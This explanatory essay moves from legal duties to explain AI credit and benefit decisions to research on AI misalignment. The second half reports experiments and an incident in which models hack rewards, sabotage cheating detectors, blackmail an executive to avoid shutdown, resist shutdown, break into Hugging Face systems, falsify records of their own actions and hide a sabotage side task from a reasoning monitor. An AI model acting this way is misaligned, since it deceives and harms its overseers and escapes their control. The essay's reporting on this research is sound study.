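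Article 86 of the EU AI Act requires an explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, but not of how the model produced its output. It is also less clear than the GDPR about whose reasons the person receives. Suppose a loan officer follows a model's recommendation and adds reasons of his own. The bank could present his reasons as the main elements of the decision, although he might never have thought of them without the recommendation. The bank must give the explanation, though it may know little about how its supplier's model works.

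It is unclear when people can start to use this right. Most of the AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, did not postpone Article 86, but it postponed the main rules for high-risk systems in lending, hiring and public benefits to 2 December 2027. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the postponed sections include the rules that classify a system as high-risk. A bank could therefore argue that it has no high-risk system until then. A refused borrower could reply that Article 86 refers to systems listed in an annex, and that the list already exists. Neither reading is obviously wrong, so the borrower would do better to rely on the GDPR if it covers her case.

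Even after 2027, the Act will exempt many high-risk systems that were already on the market unless their developers significantly change the design. Further copies of the same type and model are also exempt. Systems meant for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply.

### One refusal, three reasons

Suppose a woman who earns $72,000 a year applies for a mortgage. She pays $900 a month on other debts. Her file includes a letter explaining that she took seven months off work after her son was born. The lender's language model reads the file and refuses the application. When the lender asks for a reason, the model writes that her debts are too high for her income.

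This is specific and easy to understand, and it sounds like something a loan officer would write. To check it, the lender changes one item at a time and runs the application again. Imagine that it gets these results:

| Change to the application | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Refused |
| Debt payments cut to $300 a month | Refused |
| Income raised to $80,000 | Refused |
| Income raised to $90,000 | Approved |
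| Letter removed | Approved |
| Letter describes seven months of training instead | Approved |

The written reason is wrong. If her debt payments were $300 a month, they would take up 5% of her income, and the model would still refuse her. If she earned $90,000 and had her actual debts, the payments would take up 12%, and the model would approve her. Her debt-to-income ratio therefore can't have decided her case. If she believed the explanation, she might pay off most of her debts, apply again and be refused again.

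The tests point to the letter, particularly the birth. A lender that gave the birth as its reason would meet Regulation B's accuracy requirement but would also be admitting to an illegal decision, because the regulation forbids lenders to assume that having children will reduce a person's income. Accuracy matters much more than plausibility because the plausible reason would have hidden the discrimination from the applicant, and perhaps from the lender too.

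Changing inputs also has weaknesses. The lender could truthfully tell the woman that an income of $90,000 would have changed the result, without mentioning the letter. This would be a poor account of the principles actually applied, although the EU judges' suggestion about varying the data might seem to allow it. Regulation B's commentary is stricter for scorecards and doesn't let lenders leave out any factor that was a principal reason.

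The method can also miss a reason. If the letter and the debts were each enough for a refusal, changing either one alone would not change the decision, and a tester might conclude that neither mattered. To catch such cases, the lender would have to change several items together. A file with 20 items has 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. A computer can run that many tests, but only on items somebody has listed, and the list might leave out something that matters, such as the letter's tone.

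Suppose researchers can trace the decision inside the model and find that features for childbirth activate features for interrupted income, which contribute to the refusal. When they suppress the childbirth features, the model approves the loan. This is the most faithful of the three reasons because it describes steps in the computation that an experiment has confirmed. Tracing could also reveal two reasons that were each sufficient for the refusal, since the features for both would be active.

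But no lender could count on getting such a trace. Anthropic's method usually failed even on short prompts, and a mortgage file is far longer. A lender that rents a closed model would also need the supplier's help. If the tracing succeeded, the applicant would still need to be told in plain words that the model refused them because they took time off after having a child, and the lender had already found this reason by changing the letter.

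For this applicant, the reason found by changing the model's inputs is most likely to satisfy the law, provided that the lender tests widely and reports everything important it finds. The traced reason would satisfy the law once translated, and the reason the model wrote would do so only if someone had checked it by other means. Tracing would be most useful for choosing what to test, as in the hospital study, where a feature for race led researchers to associations they might not have thought of.

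### Is opacity a legal bar to mortgages?

US law requires lenders to give the principal reasons for refusing credit, and a lender can often identify those reasons without looking inside the model. Amodei is right that lenders must explain refusals, but he goes too far when he treats this as a requirement to see inside the model. The best support for his claim was a 2022 CFPB circular, which the bureau withdrew a month after he published his essay in April 2025. Even when it was in force, the circular prohibited only models for which a lender could not give specific and accurate reasons.

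European law doesn't contain the bar he describes either. The GDPR restricts fully automated mortgage decisions whether the system is a language model or a scorecard that anyone can read. Where it permits them, the lender has to explain them, however complex the system is. A lender that can't explain a decision breaks the law, but it can comply by using any method that produces a true and intelligible explanation.

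Lenders can also avoid the problem by using the model for a narrower task. A language model could read payslips and bank statements and enter the figures in a form, while an ordinary scorecard makes the decision. If the model misreads $72,000 as $27,000, the lender will tell the applicant that her income was too low, and she can send the payslip again to show the mistake without knowing why the model made it. The lender loses whatever the model might have learned from the rest of the file, but some of that, such as the letter about her son, is information the lender must not use in this way.

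Opacity does make it legally risky to let a language model decide credit applications on its own. A lender can test hundreds of changes to an application and still not be certain that it has found every principal reason for a decision, and any discrimination it misses could affect thousands of applicants. Better interpretability would reduce that risk. Without it, some lenders may judge the risk too high, but that would be a business decision under uncertain law, not a legal prohibition.

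### Secrecy, expertise and complexity

Dun & Bradstreet knew the formula behind CK's score but preferred not to disclose it. Jenna Burrell's 2016 paper, *How the machine 'thinks'*, identifies three sources of opacity. A company or government may keep a system secret, as Dun & Bradstreet did. The people affected may lack the expertise to understand it. Or the system may be so complex that even experts with full access cannot follow how it reaches its results.

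Secrecy, lack of expertise and complexity each call for a different remedy. A court can order a company to disclose a secret formula, and an expert can explain the formula to someone who cannot read it. Only complexity calls for interpretability research, and models remain complex even though the Court of Justice ruled that complexity is no excuse for failing to give an explanation.

*State v. Loomis* (2016), the best-known American case about a court's use of an algorithm, was mainly about secrecy. Eric Loomis challenged his six-year prison sentence in Wisconsin because the judge had considered a score from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely defendants are to reoffend. The company that sold COMPAS would not disclose how it weighted the factors in the score. Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, because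 he could not check whether the score was accurate.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Loomis. It noted that he could check the answers and criminal record that went into the score, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. It also ordered that future reports to judges warn, among other things, that the company keeps its method secret. Loomis could therefore see the data but not how the company used it, which is roughly the position CK was in at first.

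There is little evidence that COMPAS was too complex for an expert to understand. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid showed in 2018 that a simple formula using only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions predicted reoffending about as accurately. Wisconsin could therefore have had similar accuracy from a formula short enough to print in the judgment, though this doesn't prove that COMPAS itself was simple. Interpretability tools would not have helped Loomis, because they need access to a system's internals, which the company was withholding. With that access, an expert could probably have read the weights directly.

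In 2017 a federal court allowed Houston teachers to pursue a due process claim because they had no way to check the secret performance scores that could get them fired. Idaho used a formula to set budgets for the care of adults with developmental disabilities, and at first refused to disclose it, calling it a trade secret. Once the plaintiffs' experts could examine the formula and its data, they found serious errors, and in 2016 a federal court held that the state had violated due process.

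If a state used a language model in the same way, disclosure would achieve much less. Even if the experts had every weight, they would still have to test the model with altered cases, as the mortgage lender did, or use interpretability tools. A model's complexity could therefore matter more in future cases than it has so far, but only where a public body lets the model make the judgement itself.

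### What public bodies owe

American courts require more of the government than of a private lender. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that officials must tell welfare recipients why they plan to stop their payments and give them a hearing before doing so. The decision-maker must state the reasons for the decision and the evidence behind it. The Court has not clearly extended this protection to first-time applicants. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), judges decide how much procedure is due by weighing what the person stands to lose, how likely a mistake is, how much an extra safeguard would reduce mistakes, and how much it would burden the government.

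For many benefits, applicants can check the reason they are owed without knowing anything about the model. If a family may earn no more than $2,000 a month to qualify, and the office refuses a mother because she earns $2,300, she can dispute the figure or the rule. Whether the refusal is right doesn't depend on how the model processed her form. Credit is different because no law sets out who deserves a mortgage. A lender can only report what it relied on, so its explanation is useless if it doesn't describe that accurately.

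Benefit decisions are more like credit decisions when officials use judgement, for instance to decide how much care a disabled person needs or whom to investigate for fraud, because there may be no figure to dispute. A person who decides the case afresh, without seeing the model's output, can still correct an error, but only for people who appeal. If an agency wrongly refuses 500 people and one in ten of them appeals, a perfect appeals process corrects 50 mistakes. People are more likely to appeal when the reason they're given lets them see that something is wrong.

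The rules for US federal agencies rely on testing and appeals more than on explanation. The White House's Office of Management and Budget set them out in April 2025 in memorandum M-25-21. AI counts as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions, including those about benefits, that have a legal or other significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before use, assess its likely effects, monitor it and train the staff who oversee it. Affected people should have timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. Agencies had a year to adopt these measures and must stop using systems that do not comply, unless a senior official grants a waiver.

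None of this requires an agency to know how a model works inside. The memorandum replaced one from 2024 that required agencies to notify people when AI had influenced a decision against them, and strongly encouraged agencies to explain such decisions. Both memoranda applied only to federal agencies. States run Medicaid and unemployment insurance, so someone in the position of the Idaho plaintiffs would still have to rely on state law and the constitutional right to due process.

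## Why might a model pursue goals nobody intended?

The mortgage model that turned a woman down because of a letter about her son relied on a pattern that nobody had chosen. A model that only approves or refuses applications can at worst give a wrong answer, but an agent that has learned the wrong aim can use all its skill to achieve it, taking many steps with real tools. Researchers call a model misaligned when it pursues aims its developers or operators did not intend. A gap in the training data is enough to cause this.

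### Two aims with the same score

Suppose a company trains an agent to pay its invoices. It uses old invoices, some genuine and some fraudulent, and rewards the agent for each one it handles correctly. The company wants the agent to pay only for what the company ordered. But all the genuine invoices happen to come from suppliers the company had paid before, and all the fraudulent ones from strangers. An agent that aims to pay familiar suppliers therefore earns the same reward in training as one that aims to pay for what the company ordered.

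| Invoice | Aim A: pay for what the company ordered | Aim B: pay familiar suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Training: ordered, familiar supplier (900) | Pays | Pays |
| Training: not ordered, stranger (100) | Refuses | Refuses |
| In use: ordered, new supplier | Pays | Refuses |
| In use: not ordered, familiar supplier | Refuses | Pays |

The two aims earn the same reward on every training invoice, so nothing in the rewards favours the intended one. A perfect score can't tell an observer which aim the agent has learned either. By Bayes' rule,

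P(A | score) / P(B | score) = P(A) / P(B) × P(score | A) / P(score | B)

The agent would get a perfect score with either aim, so the last fraction is 1 and the score doesn't change the odds. A million more invoices of the same kind wouldn't change them either. Which aim the agent learns then depends largely on which is easier to learn, and checking a name against past payments is easier than comparing an invoice with an order and a delivery note. The two aims lead to different decisions only when a new supplier sends its first bill, or when a criminal takes over an old supplier's email account.

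When only a single decision is involved, this is just a bad rule, like the one about asthma. We can say a system has an aim when it adapts its steps to reach the same end in different circumstances. If the agent tracks down missing paperwork or asks another department for approval whenever a familiar supplier's payment is held up, we can predict its next step better from its aim than from a list of its habits.

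### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this failure in a video game called CoinRun. A character starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only thing that earns points. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the trained agent kept its skill at dodging obstacles but used it to run to the end of the level, generally ignoring the coin.

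They call this goal misgeneralisation and define it by comparing two explanations of the agent's behaviour. Let τ be the sequence of states and actions in a game. The first explanation is that the agent pursues some goal R:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R)

Here p(τ | R) is how likely an agent pursuing R would be to produce τ, and η(R) is how plausible R was beforehand. A similar sum, p_device(τ), covers procedures that pursue no goal. An agent has misgeneralised its goal if it earns little reward in the new setting and p_agent(τ) is still larger than p_device(τ) on average. The definition concerns only behaviour, so it applies whether or not the network contains anything resembling a stored goal.

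Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, equivalent to 20 of the company's 1,000 invoices, greatly improved the agent's pursuit of it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a repeat of the experiment in which an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could collect them anywhere. But developers can only vary what they have thought of. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then let it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, and they could not have predicted from its training record whether it would follow colour or shape.

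In another game, the agent earned points for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every key was always worthwhile. When researchers supplied twice as many keys as chests, the agent still routinely collected all the keys before it opened the remaining chests. It had learned to pursue keys as a goal in themselves, although they were useful only for opening chests. These were small game-playing networks, and researchers disagree about how far language models have stable aims of this kind.

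### Cheating, wrong goals and deception

Misaligned behaviour can come from a faulty reward, from a good reward that leaves the aim ambiguous (goal misgeneralisation), or from a model that hides what it is doing. Each problem needs a different remedy, but researchers do not always distinguish them. For example, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, lists goal misgeneralisation among the terms for reward hacking and closely related problems.

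Reward hacking means scoring well on the measure used in training without doing the intended task. If the company rewarded the payment agent whenever a program found a matching order on file, the agent could earn the reward by writing the order itself. The survey argues that gaps between the measure and the task are hard to avoid, because training has to reduce everything people want to a score or a pass mark. The company can respond by fixing the measure.

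An agent that learned to pay familiar suppliers received only correct rewards, so it did not exploit a flaw in the measure. Rather than change the measure, the company should add training invoices that break the pattern, such as incorrect invoices from familiar suppliers.

To deceive, a model must also distinguish what its overseers want from what it is pursuing, and hide the difference from them. A deceptive payment agent would handle invoices properly whenever an auditor might be watching, so a better measure or more varied invoices would not be enough. A false statement, such as Claude's account of how it adds numbers, does not by itself show deception.

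### Training on bad code

Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) produced the best-known evidence that language models can become broadly misaligned by accident. They trained GPT-4o further on about 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning it. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as praising tyrants or recommending that AI rule over people. The original model almost never did so.

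*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes two control experiments that help explain the result. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same kind of insecure code when the user had asked for it for educational purposes. The flawed code therefore can't be the whole cause. A plausible explanation is that the examples fit two lessons equally well, to write insecure code or to act like somebody who doesn't care what happens to the user. The broader lesson fits less well when the user has an innocent reason for the request.

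It is less clear how deep the change goes. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model from the Qwen family on risky financial advice, then on good advice, then on risky advice again. At regular intervals they collected 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions, and another model graded them. The misalignment appeared as expected. Forty examples of good advice seemed to remove it, and the model then resisted attempts to bring it back.

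But the good answers in the training data were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and further bad advice could misalign the model again. The misaligned model gave harmful answers to harmless questions, but its responses to a standard set of harmful requests changed little. Rao and colleagues conclude that both the misalignment and its reversal depend heavily on superficial features of the data. The misalignment can be reproduced, but a model that can lose and regain it this easily may not have acquired a lasting goal.

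### Training that rewards cheating

Nobody would deliberately train a commercial assistant on sabotaged code, so in November 2025 Anthropic's researchers tested whether ordinary training could have a similar effect if it accidentally rewarded cheating. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. As they expected, the model learned to cheat.

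Other kinds of misbehaviour, which the training had never rewarded, increased at the same point. When the researchers asked the model to help write a program to detect such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time, and its detectors were only 65% as effective as those from a model that had not learned to cheat. In half of its responses to questions about its goals, it reasoned about pretending to be aligned. Standard safety training then made it behave well in ordinary conversation, but much of the misalignment remained when it worked as an agent. A company that tested such a model mainly by chatting with it would have underestimated the misalignment.

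Oddly, the remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It cheated as much as before, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared. As with the educational requests for insecure code, what the model learned from an act seems to have depended on whether the act broke a rule.

This is stronger evidence than the earlier experiment, because the tasks were real and the reward came from actual tests. It still doesn't show how often the problem arises in products, since the researchers taught the model how to cheat and chose tasks where cheating worked.

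### Blackmail in a staged office

Other experiments put a finished model in a difficult position. In June 2025, Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers as email assistants at fictional companies. In the best-known scenario, the model reads that an executive will shut it down that afternoon and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of trials, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

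Anthropic removed possible causes of the blackmail one at a time. Most models still resorted to blackmail when they had no assigned goal and when the emails promised that their replacement would have the same goals. Some reasoned that they had served the company well, so shutting them down must be bad for it. Others doubted the promise. An explicit instruction not to do such things reduced the blackmail rate in one test from 96% to 37%.

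These rates are weak evidence of how models behave in ordinary offices. The scenario put a threat, a secret and a deadline in a handful of emails and left the model few other ways to respond. Google DeepMind researchers found that in such tests, scheming and sabotage for self-preservation dropped to almost nothing when the prompt did not stress the importance of the model's goal, according to Fortune (2026). They also noted that business prompts hardly ever stress a goal in this way.

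The wording of the goal can't explain every result. A team from Berkeley and Santa Cruz tested whether models would protect other models, using prompts that, one of the researchers told Fortune, did not stress any goal. In 99.7% of trials, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism for another model it had worked well with. The scenarios were still artificial.

### Why a Gemini model avoided shutdown

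In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers challenged claims that models act to preserve themselves. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, had reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a set of maths problems. The Google DeepMind team built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro, in which the model had to request problems one at a time and submit all its answers at the end. On the third request, it was told that asking for the next problem would shut its machine down.

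| What the researchers changed | Gemini 2.5 Pro complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% |
| Warned it in advance to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Said that allowing shutdown took priority over the task | 100% |
| Also said that a newer model would replace it | 100% |
| Moved the shutdown to after the task | 100% |

Each figure comes from 1,000 trials, judged by a strict standard under which a model that tried to save its work first was counted as failing to comply. The researchers found in the model's reasoning text that it was usually trying to complete its task or avoid losing its progress, and that it often considered whether the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle. Clear instructions also worked for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. The threat of replacement did not bring the model's resistance back, as it should have if the model valued its survival for its own sake.

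A thousand trials without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 3 in 1,000, and the researchers don't claim that their wording would work everywhere. Palisade's own attempts to clarify the instructions had not fully stopped the resistance. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* covers more than 100,000 trials with 13 models and also finds that wording affects the behaviour. Strangely, models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, where operators normally set rules.

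The Google DeepMind researchers see resistance to shutdown under unclear instructions as a risk of accidents rather than a sign that the model has its own agenda. A sceptic can reply that staying switched on helps with almost any task, so a capable model will tend to resist shutdown whatever its task, even if it places no value on survival itself. An operator can explicitly forbid such resistance, but would have to forbid every other harmful step that is useful for the task as well. If models take their goals from their instructions, however, an operator could also state a general limit that overrides the task. How well that works depends largely on whether the model obeys the limit in situations nobody described.

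The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tried to measure how far such behaviour follows from a model's incentives. Its paper *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* reports on more than 600,000 runs with 23 models in 11 artificial settings. In some settings, a model could delete messages that might lead people to restrict it. AISI randomly varied 12 factors. Six were strategic, such as whether the model's goal conflicted with the operators' or whether anyone was monitoring it. The other six included the date and how clearly the instructions forbade misbehaviour.

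Strategic factors accounted for roughly half of the changes in behaviour. A conflict of goals raised the odds of a forbidden action by a factor of about 1.5, which would raise a rate of 10% to about 14%. AISI takes this as evidence that earlier examples partly reflected genuine misalignment in those situations, but says a different choice of factors might have given a different split. It also can't tell why a conflict of goals has this effect. The model may be pursuing its own goal, or the conflict may draw its attention to the chance to delete something.

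### What the Hugging Face agents were after

In July 2026, misaligned agents did damage during a test that was not designed to provoke misbehavior. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws, using tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to have no contact with one another. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

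Early reports said the agents were searching for answers. Fortune (2026) wrote in late July that they had been looking for material that would help them pass the test, and a Hugging Face employee told the magazine that the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things". A month later, two researchers from the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research published their findings after six days at OpenAI. They concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored.

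They examined the reasoning text of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and sorted the motives they found in it. An agent could have several motives.

| Motive expressed | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring program, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

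About 60 agents mainly wanted to learn about the scoring, and about 30 mainly wanted to find solutions or records. The test helps explain this. An estimated 30–40% of the target programs could not be broken in the way the instructions required, and many of the agents that joined in had been given such tasks. They soon worked out what the correct final answer would look like, but believed that the scoring program would also check how they obtained it. Wijk and colleagues understand that it made no such check. If so, the agents attacked another company largely to get around a check that didn't exist.

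This is reward hacking on a large scale, and unclear instructions don't excuse it as they did in the Gemini study, because the agents were told that only the specified method would count. They often wrote that their actions were outside the task, and one noted that its user had authorised only the target server, not Hugging Face's systems. A few held back. One refused to join the attack, and another vetoed a plan to email a real person for access because it amounted to manipulation. But ethical doubts rarely changed what the agents did. In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found three to six cases of an agent considering whether to alert a human, and no case of one doing so.

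Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances, because the results would help the other agents. This is hard to explain by a desire for a high score or a simple drive for self-preservation. OpenAI had trained the agents to work with other agents in certain cases, and that behaviour may have carried over to a group that nobody had authorised. If so, this would be a goal that generalised wrongly, but the investigators did not examine the training.

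At least a fifth of the agents also showed clear interest in falsifying the record of their own actions. In the cases the investigators saw, the purpose was always to fool the automatic scoring. The investigators found only rare and weak signs of agents reasoning about how to hide from humans, but this doesn't rule out such plans, because agents don't necessarily write down everything that influences them.

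The investigators had to use GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material. About 5% of the agents in the attack also ran on that model, and nearly all the others ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The investigators found that GPT-5.6 Sol made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. They had no time to check the classification of motives closely, so the figures of 97 and 60 are rough.

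OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) itself describes actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company traced the behaviour back to May, more than two months before the attack, and called it a failure of alignment as much as of security. The incident partly answers the complaint that misalignment appears only in invented scenarios. The conditions were unusual, with impossible tasks, huge numbers of agents and weakened safeguards. But businesses also assign impossible tasks, such as reconciling accounts when a receipt is missing, and a payment agent that forged the receipt would be making the same kind of choice.

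### Inferring a motive from behaviour

Suppose a coding agent inserts a bug into the program that monitors it. Aditya and Gerson, who investigated similar cases during the MATS research programme, point out that the agent may be scheming or may simply have made a mistake. The bug looks the same in both cases, but each requires a different remedy from the developer. *Model Incrimination* (2026) likewise argues that concerning behaviour does not prove misalignment, because confusion can also cause such behaviour.

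Aditya and Gerson look for a model's motive much as the mortgage lender looked for its reason, by changing one part of the situation and running it again. In one case, they found that DeepSeek R1 deceived people about a sabotaged test in order to stay consistent with its earlier behaviour, which the researchers had written for it. Other models they studied did not do this.

The method can also make good behaviour look less admirable. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, was asked to improve an email seeking money from investors. The company's files included a legal review showing that its main client used the product to monitor an ethnic minority in Myanmar. In 65% of runs the model added a warning to the email. Moral concern seems to explain part of this, since removing the ethical content reduced the rate to 35%, more than any other single change. But the rate also depended on who would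 receive the email. It was 88% for the company's board, 29% for a reporter, 23% for a regulator and 11% for landlords. A model concerned only about the surveillance should have warned the regulator at least as often as the board. The model's own explanations didn't establish its motive, because it endorsed many at once.

Such tests work only if somebody thinks of a case in which the possible motives lead to different actions. For the payment agent, one such case is an invoice from a new supplier. It also helps if the model behaves as it would outside a test. Kimi K2.5 warned the investors about equally often whether or not its reasoning mentioned that the situation might be a test. In Anthropic's blackmail experiment, by contrast, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the runs in which it concluded that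 the situation was a test. A tester who saw only the second group would have thought the model much safer than the first group suggests. The developer could identify the two groups because the model had written down its conclusion, which it may not always do.

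## What has looking inside models revealed about their aims?

When a model doesn't write down its reasons, researchers can look for its aims in its activations. But nobody knows the true aims of a commercial model, so nobody can check whether a reading of its activations is right. Researchers therefore practised on models whose aims they had chosen themselves.

### A model with a planted motive

In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a study of a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that they had trained to have a secret aim. Companies often train assistants using a reward model, a second network that scores answers roughly as human raters would. The researchers trained Claude on documents about invented flaws in such reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and then rewarded it for exploiting some of the flaws.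 It also exploited flaws it knew only from the documents, so it had learned the general aim of doing whatever reward models supposedly like, rather than just a list of habits. The researchers also trained it not to admit to this aim.

The model showed dozens of seemingly unrelated oddities, such as putting chocolate in every recipe, asking for tips and breaking coding conventions. Four teams tried to find the single motive behind them without knowing how the researchers had trained the model. The three teams that had its weights and training data succeeded. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages as a customer would, failed.

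The successful teams used unusual prompts, searches of the training data and a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder's features could point a team towards the subject of reward models, but the proof came from the invented documents. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which presents a newer tool, acknowledges that interpretability tools had succeeded in this exercise by helping auditors trace odd behaviour back to the training data that caused it. The experiment therefore can't show how much auditors could learn from the weights without the data. A developer may also have no such documents to find. The payment agent's preference for familiar suppliers, for example, came from ordinary invoices.

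### Automated auditors

Human teams can play such an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic has since used other models as auditors. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that one of these agents, which holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel, uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test built from 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. Each version has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving Anthropic's researchers nothing but positive feedback. A small Claude model investigated each version and made ten guesses at the planted behaviour, succeeding if any was right. Using chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The most helpful extra tool, which did not use the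 Llama model's internals, raised this to 58.0%.

The results depended heavily on how the researchers had planted and hidden the behaviour. Some versions learned it from documents that described it, and others from conversations that demonstrated it. The researchers then trained every version not to confess by showing it answers that kept the behaviour secret, and they also penalised some versions for confessing. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on versions that had learned from documents and received no penalties, but in 22.2% on versions that had learned from demonstrations and been penalised. Auditors should expect a success rate closer to the lower figure if a real model picks up a bad aim through practice and its training also happens to punish admissions. Even that may be optimistic, since Sheshadri and colleagues note that planting a behaviour changes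 a small and fairly readable part of a model, whereas an aim that arises by itself might be more diffuse.

The agents also missed evidence they already had. One planted behaviour was to write programs that pass specific tests without solving the problem. A sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, which was a good clue, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A planted aim is easier to recognise when it has a distinctive subject. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes models trained to advertise a fictional dessert, Lunaria Mousse, and reports features whose strongest examples named the brand.

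In these tests, whether a model hides its aims matters more than anything else. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage Anthropic but not to conceal it. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three and flagged neither of two harmless models. Two is too few to measure the rate of false alarms, since an auditor who wrongly flags half of all harmless models would still have a one in four chance of flagging neither.

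### Turning activations into sentences

In May 2026, Anthropic tried Marks's game again with a tool that produces sentences instead of lists of features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation h and writes a short text z about it. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the average of

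‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the rebuilt activation. The researchers score the result as

1 − (average of ‖h − R(z)‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. A tool that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Theirs reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

In a hard version of the game, an auditing agent with this tool named the planted motive in 12% to 15% of its attempts, without access to the training data. Without the tool, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The tool clearly helped, but the agent still failed at least 85% of the time.

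A good score doesn't guarantee a true explanation. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) points out that reconstruction checks only whether a text contains enough to regenerate the activation. The verbalizer could score well by repeating what the model has just read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train it to summarise the preceding text, and this alone typically brings the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. The explanations also contain invented details, and one wrongly stated that a text contained the words "Wearing my white jacket". The researchers therefore look for themes that recur across neighbouring tokens and try to confirm them by other means.

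In one such confirmation, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The verbalizer's explanation of the activation at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the explanation, rebuilt the activation from both the original and the edited versions, and steered the model with the difference between the two. The model then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" about half the time, so the explanation had identified something that affected the output.

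In another case, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or Arabic. The explanations suggested that it had taken the user for a native speaker of that language. This led the researchers to training examples in which somebody had translated the question into English but not the answer. This finding is easy to trust because the fault is in the training data, where anyone with access can inspect it. Researchers can seldom confirm claims about a model's motives in this way.

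### What the reasoning text leaves out

Developers need tools for looking inside a model partly because its chain of thought does not reliably give its reasons. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in 2025 in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured answer C. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably influenced it, and a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

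The researchers also trained models on tasks with a flaw that let them earn the reward by cheating. The models learned to use the flaw in more than 99% of cases, but in most tasks their reasoning mentioned it less than 2% of the time. A company that searched the reasoning text for signs of cheating would have missed nearly all of it.

However, a model can easily use a hint without writing anything down, while a plan with many steps is harder to carry out without notes. Anthropic tests this by giving a model a long task and a harmful side task, and telling it to complete both without raising the suspicion of a second model that monitors its reasoning. When given as much room to reason as possible, Claude Opus 4.6 attempted the side task in over 90% of runs, but it mentioned the task in its reasoning nearly every time, so the monitor caught it. The later Claude Mythos Preview tended to keep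 the side task out of its reasoning. It completed the task undetected in roughly 4% to 5% of runs, compared with 0% to 3% for Opus 4.6, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview.

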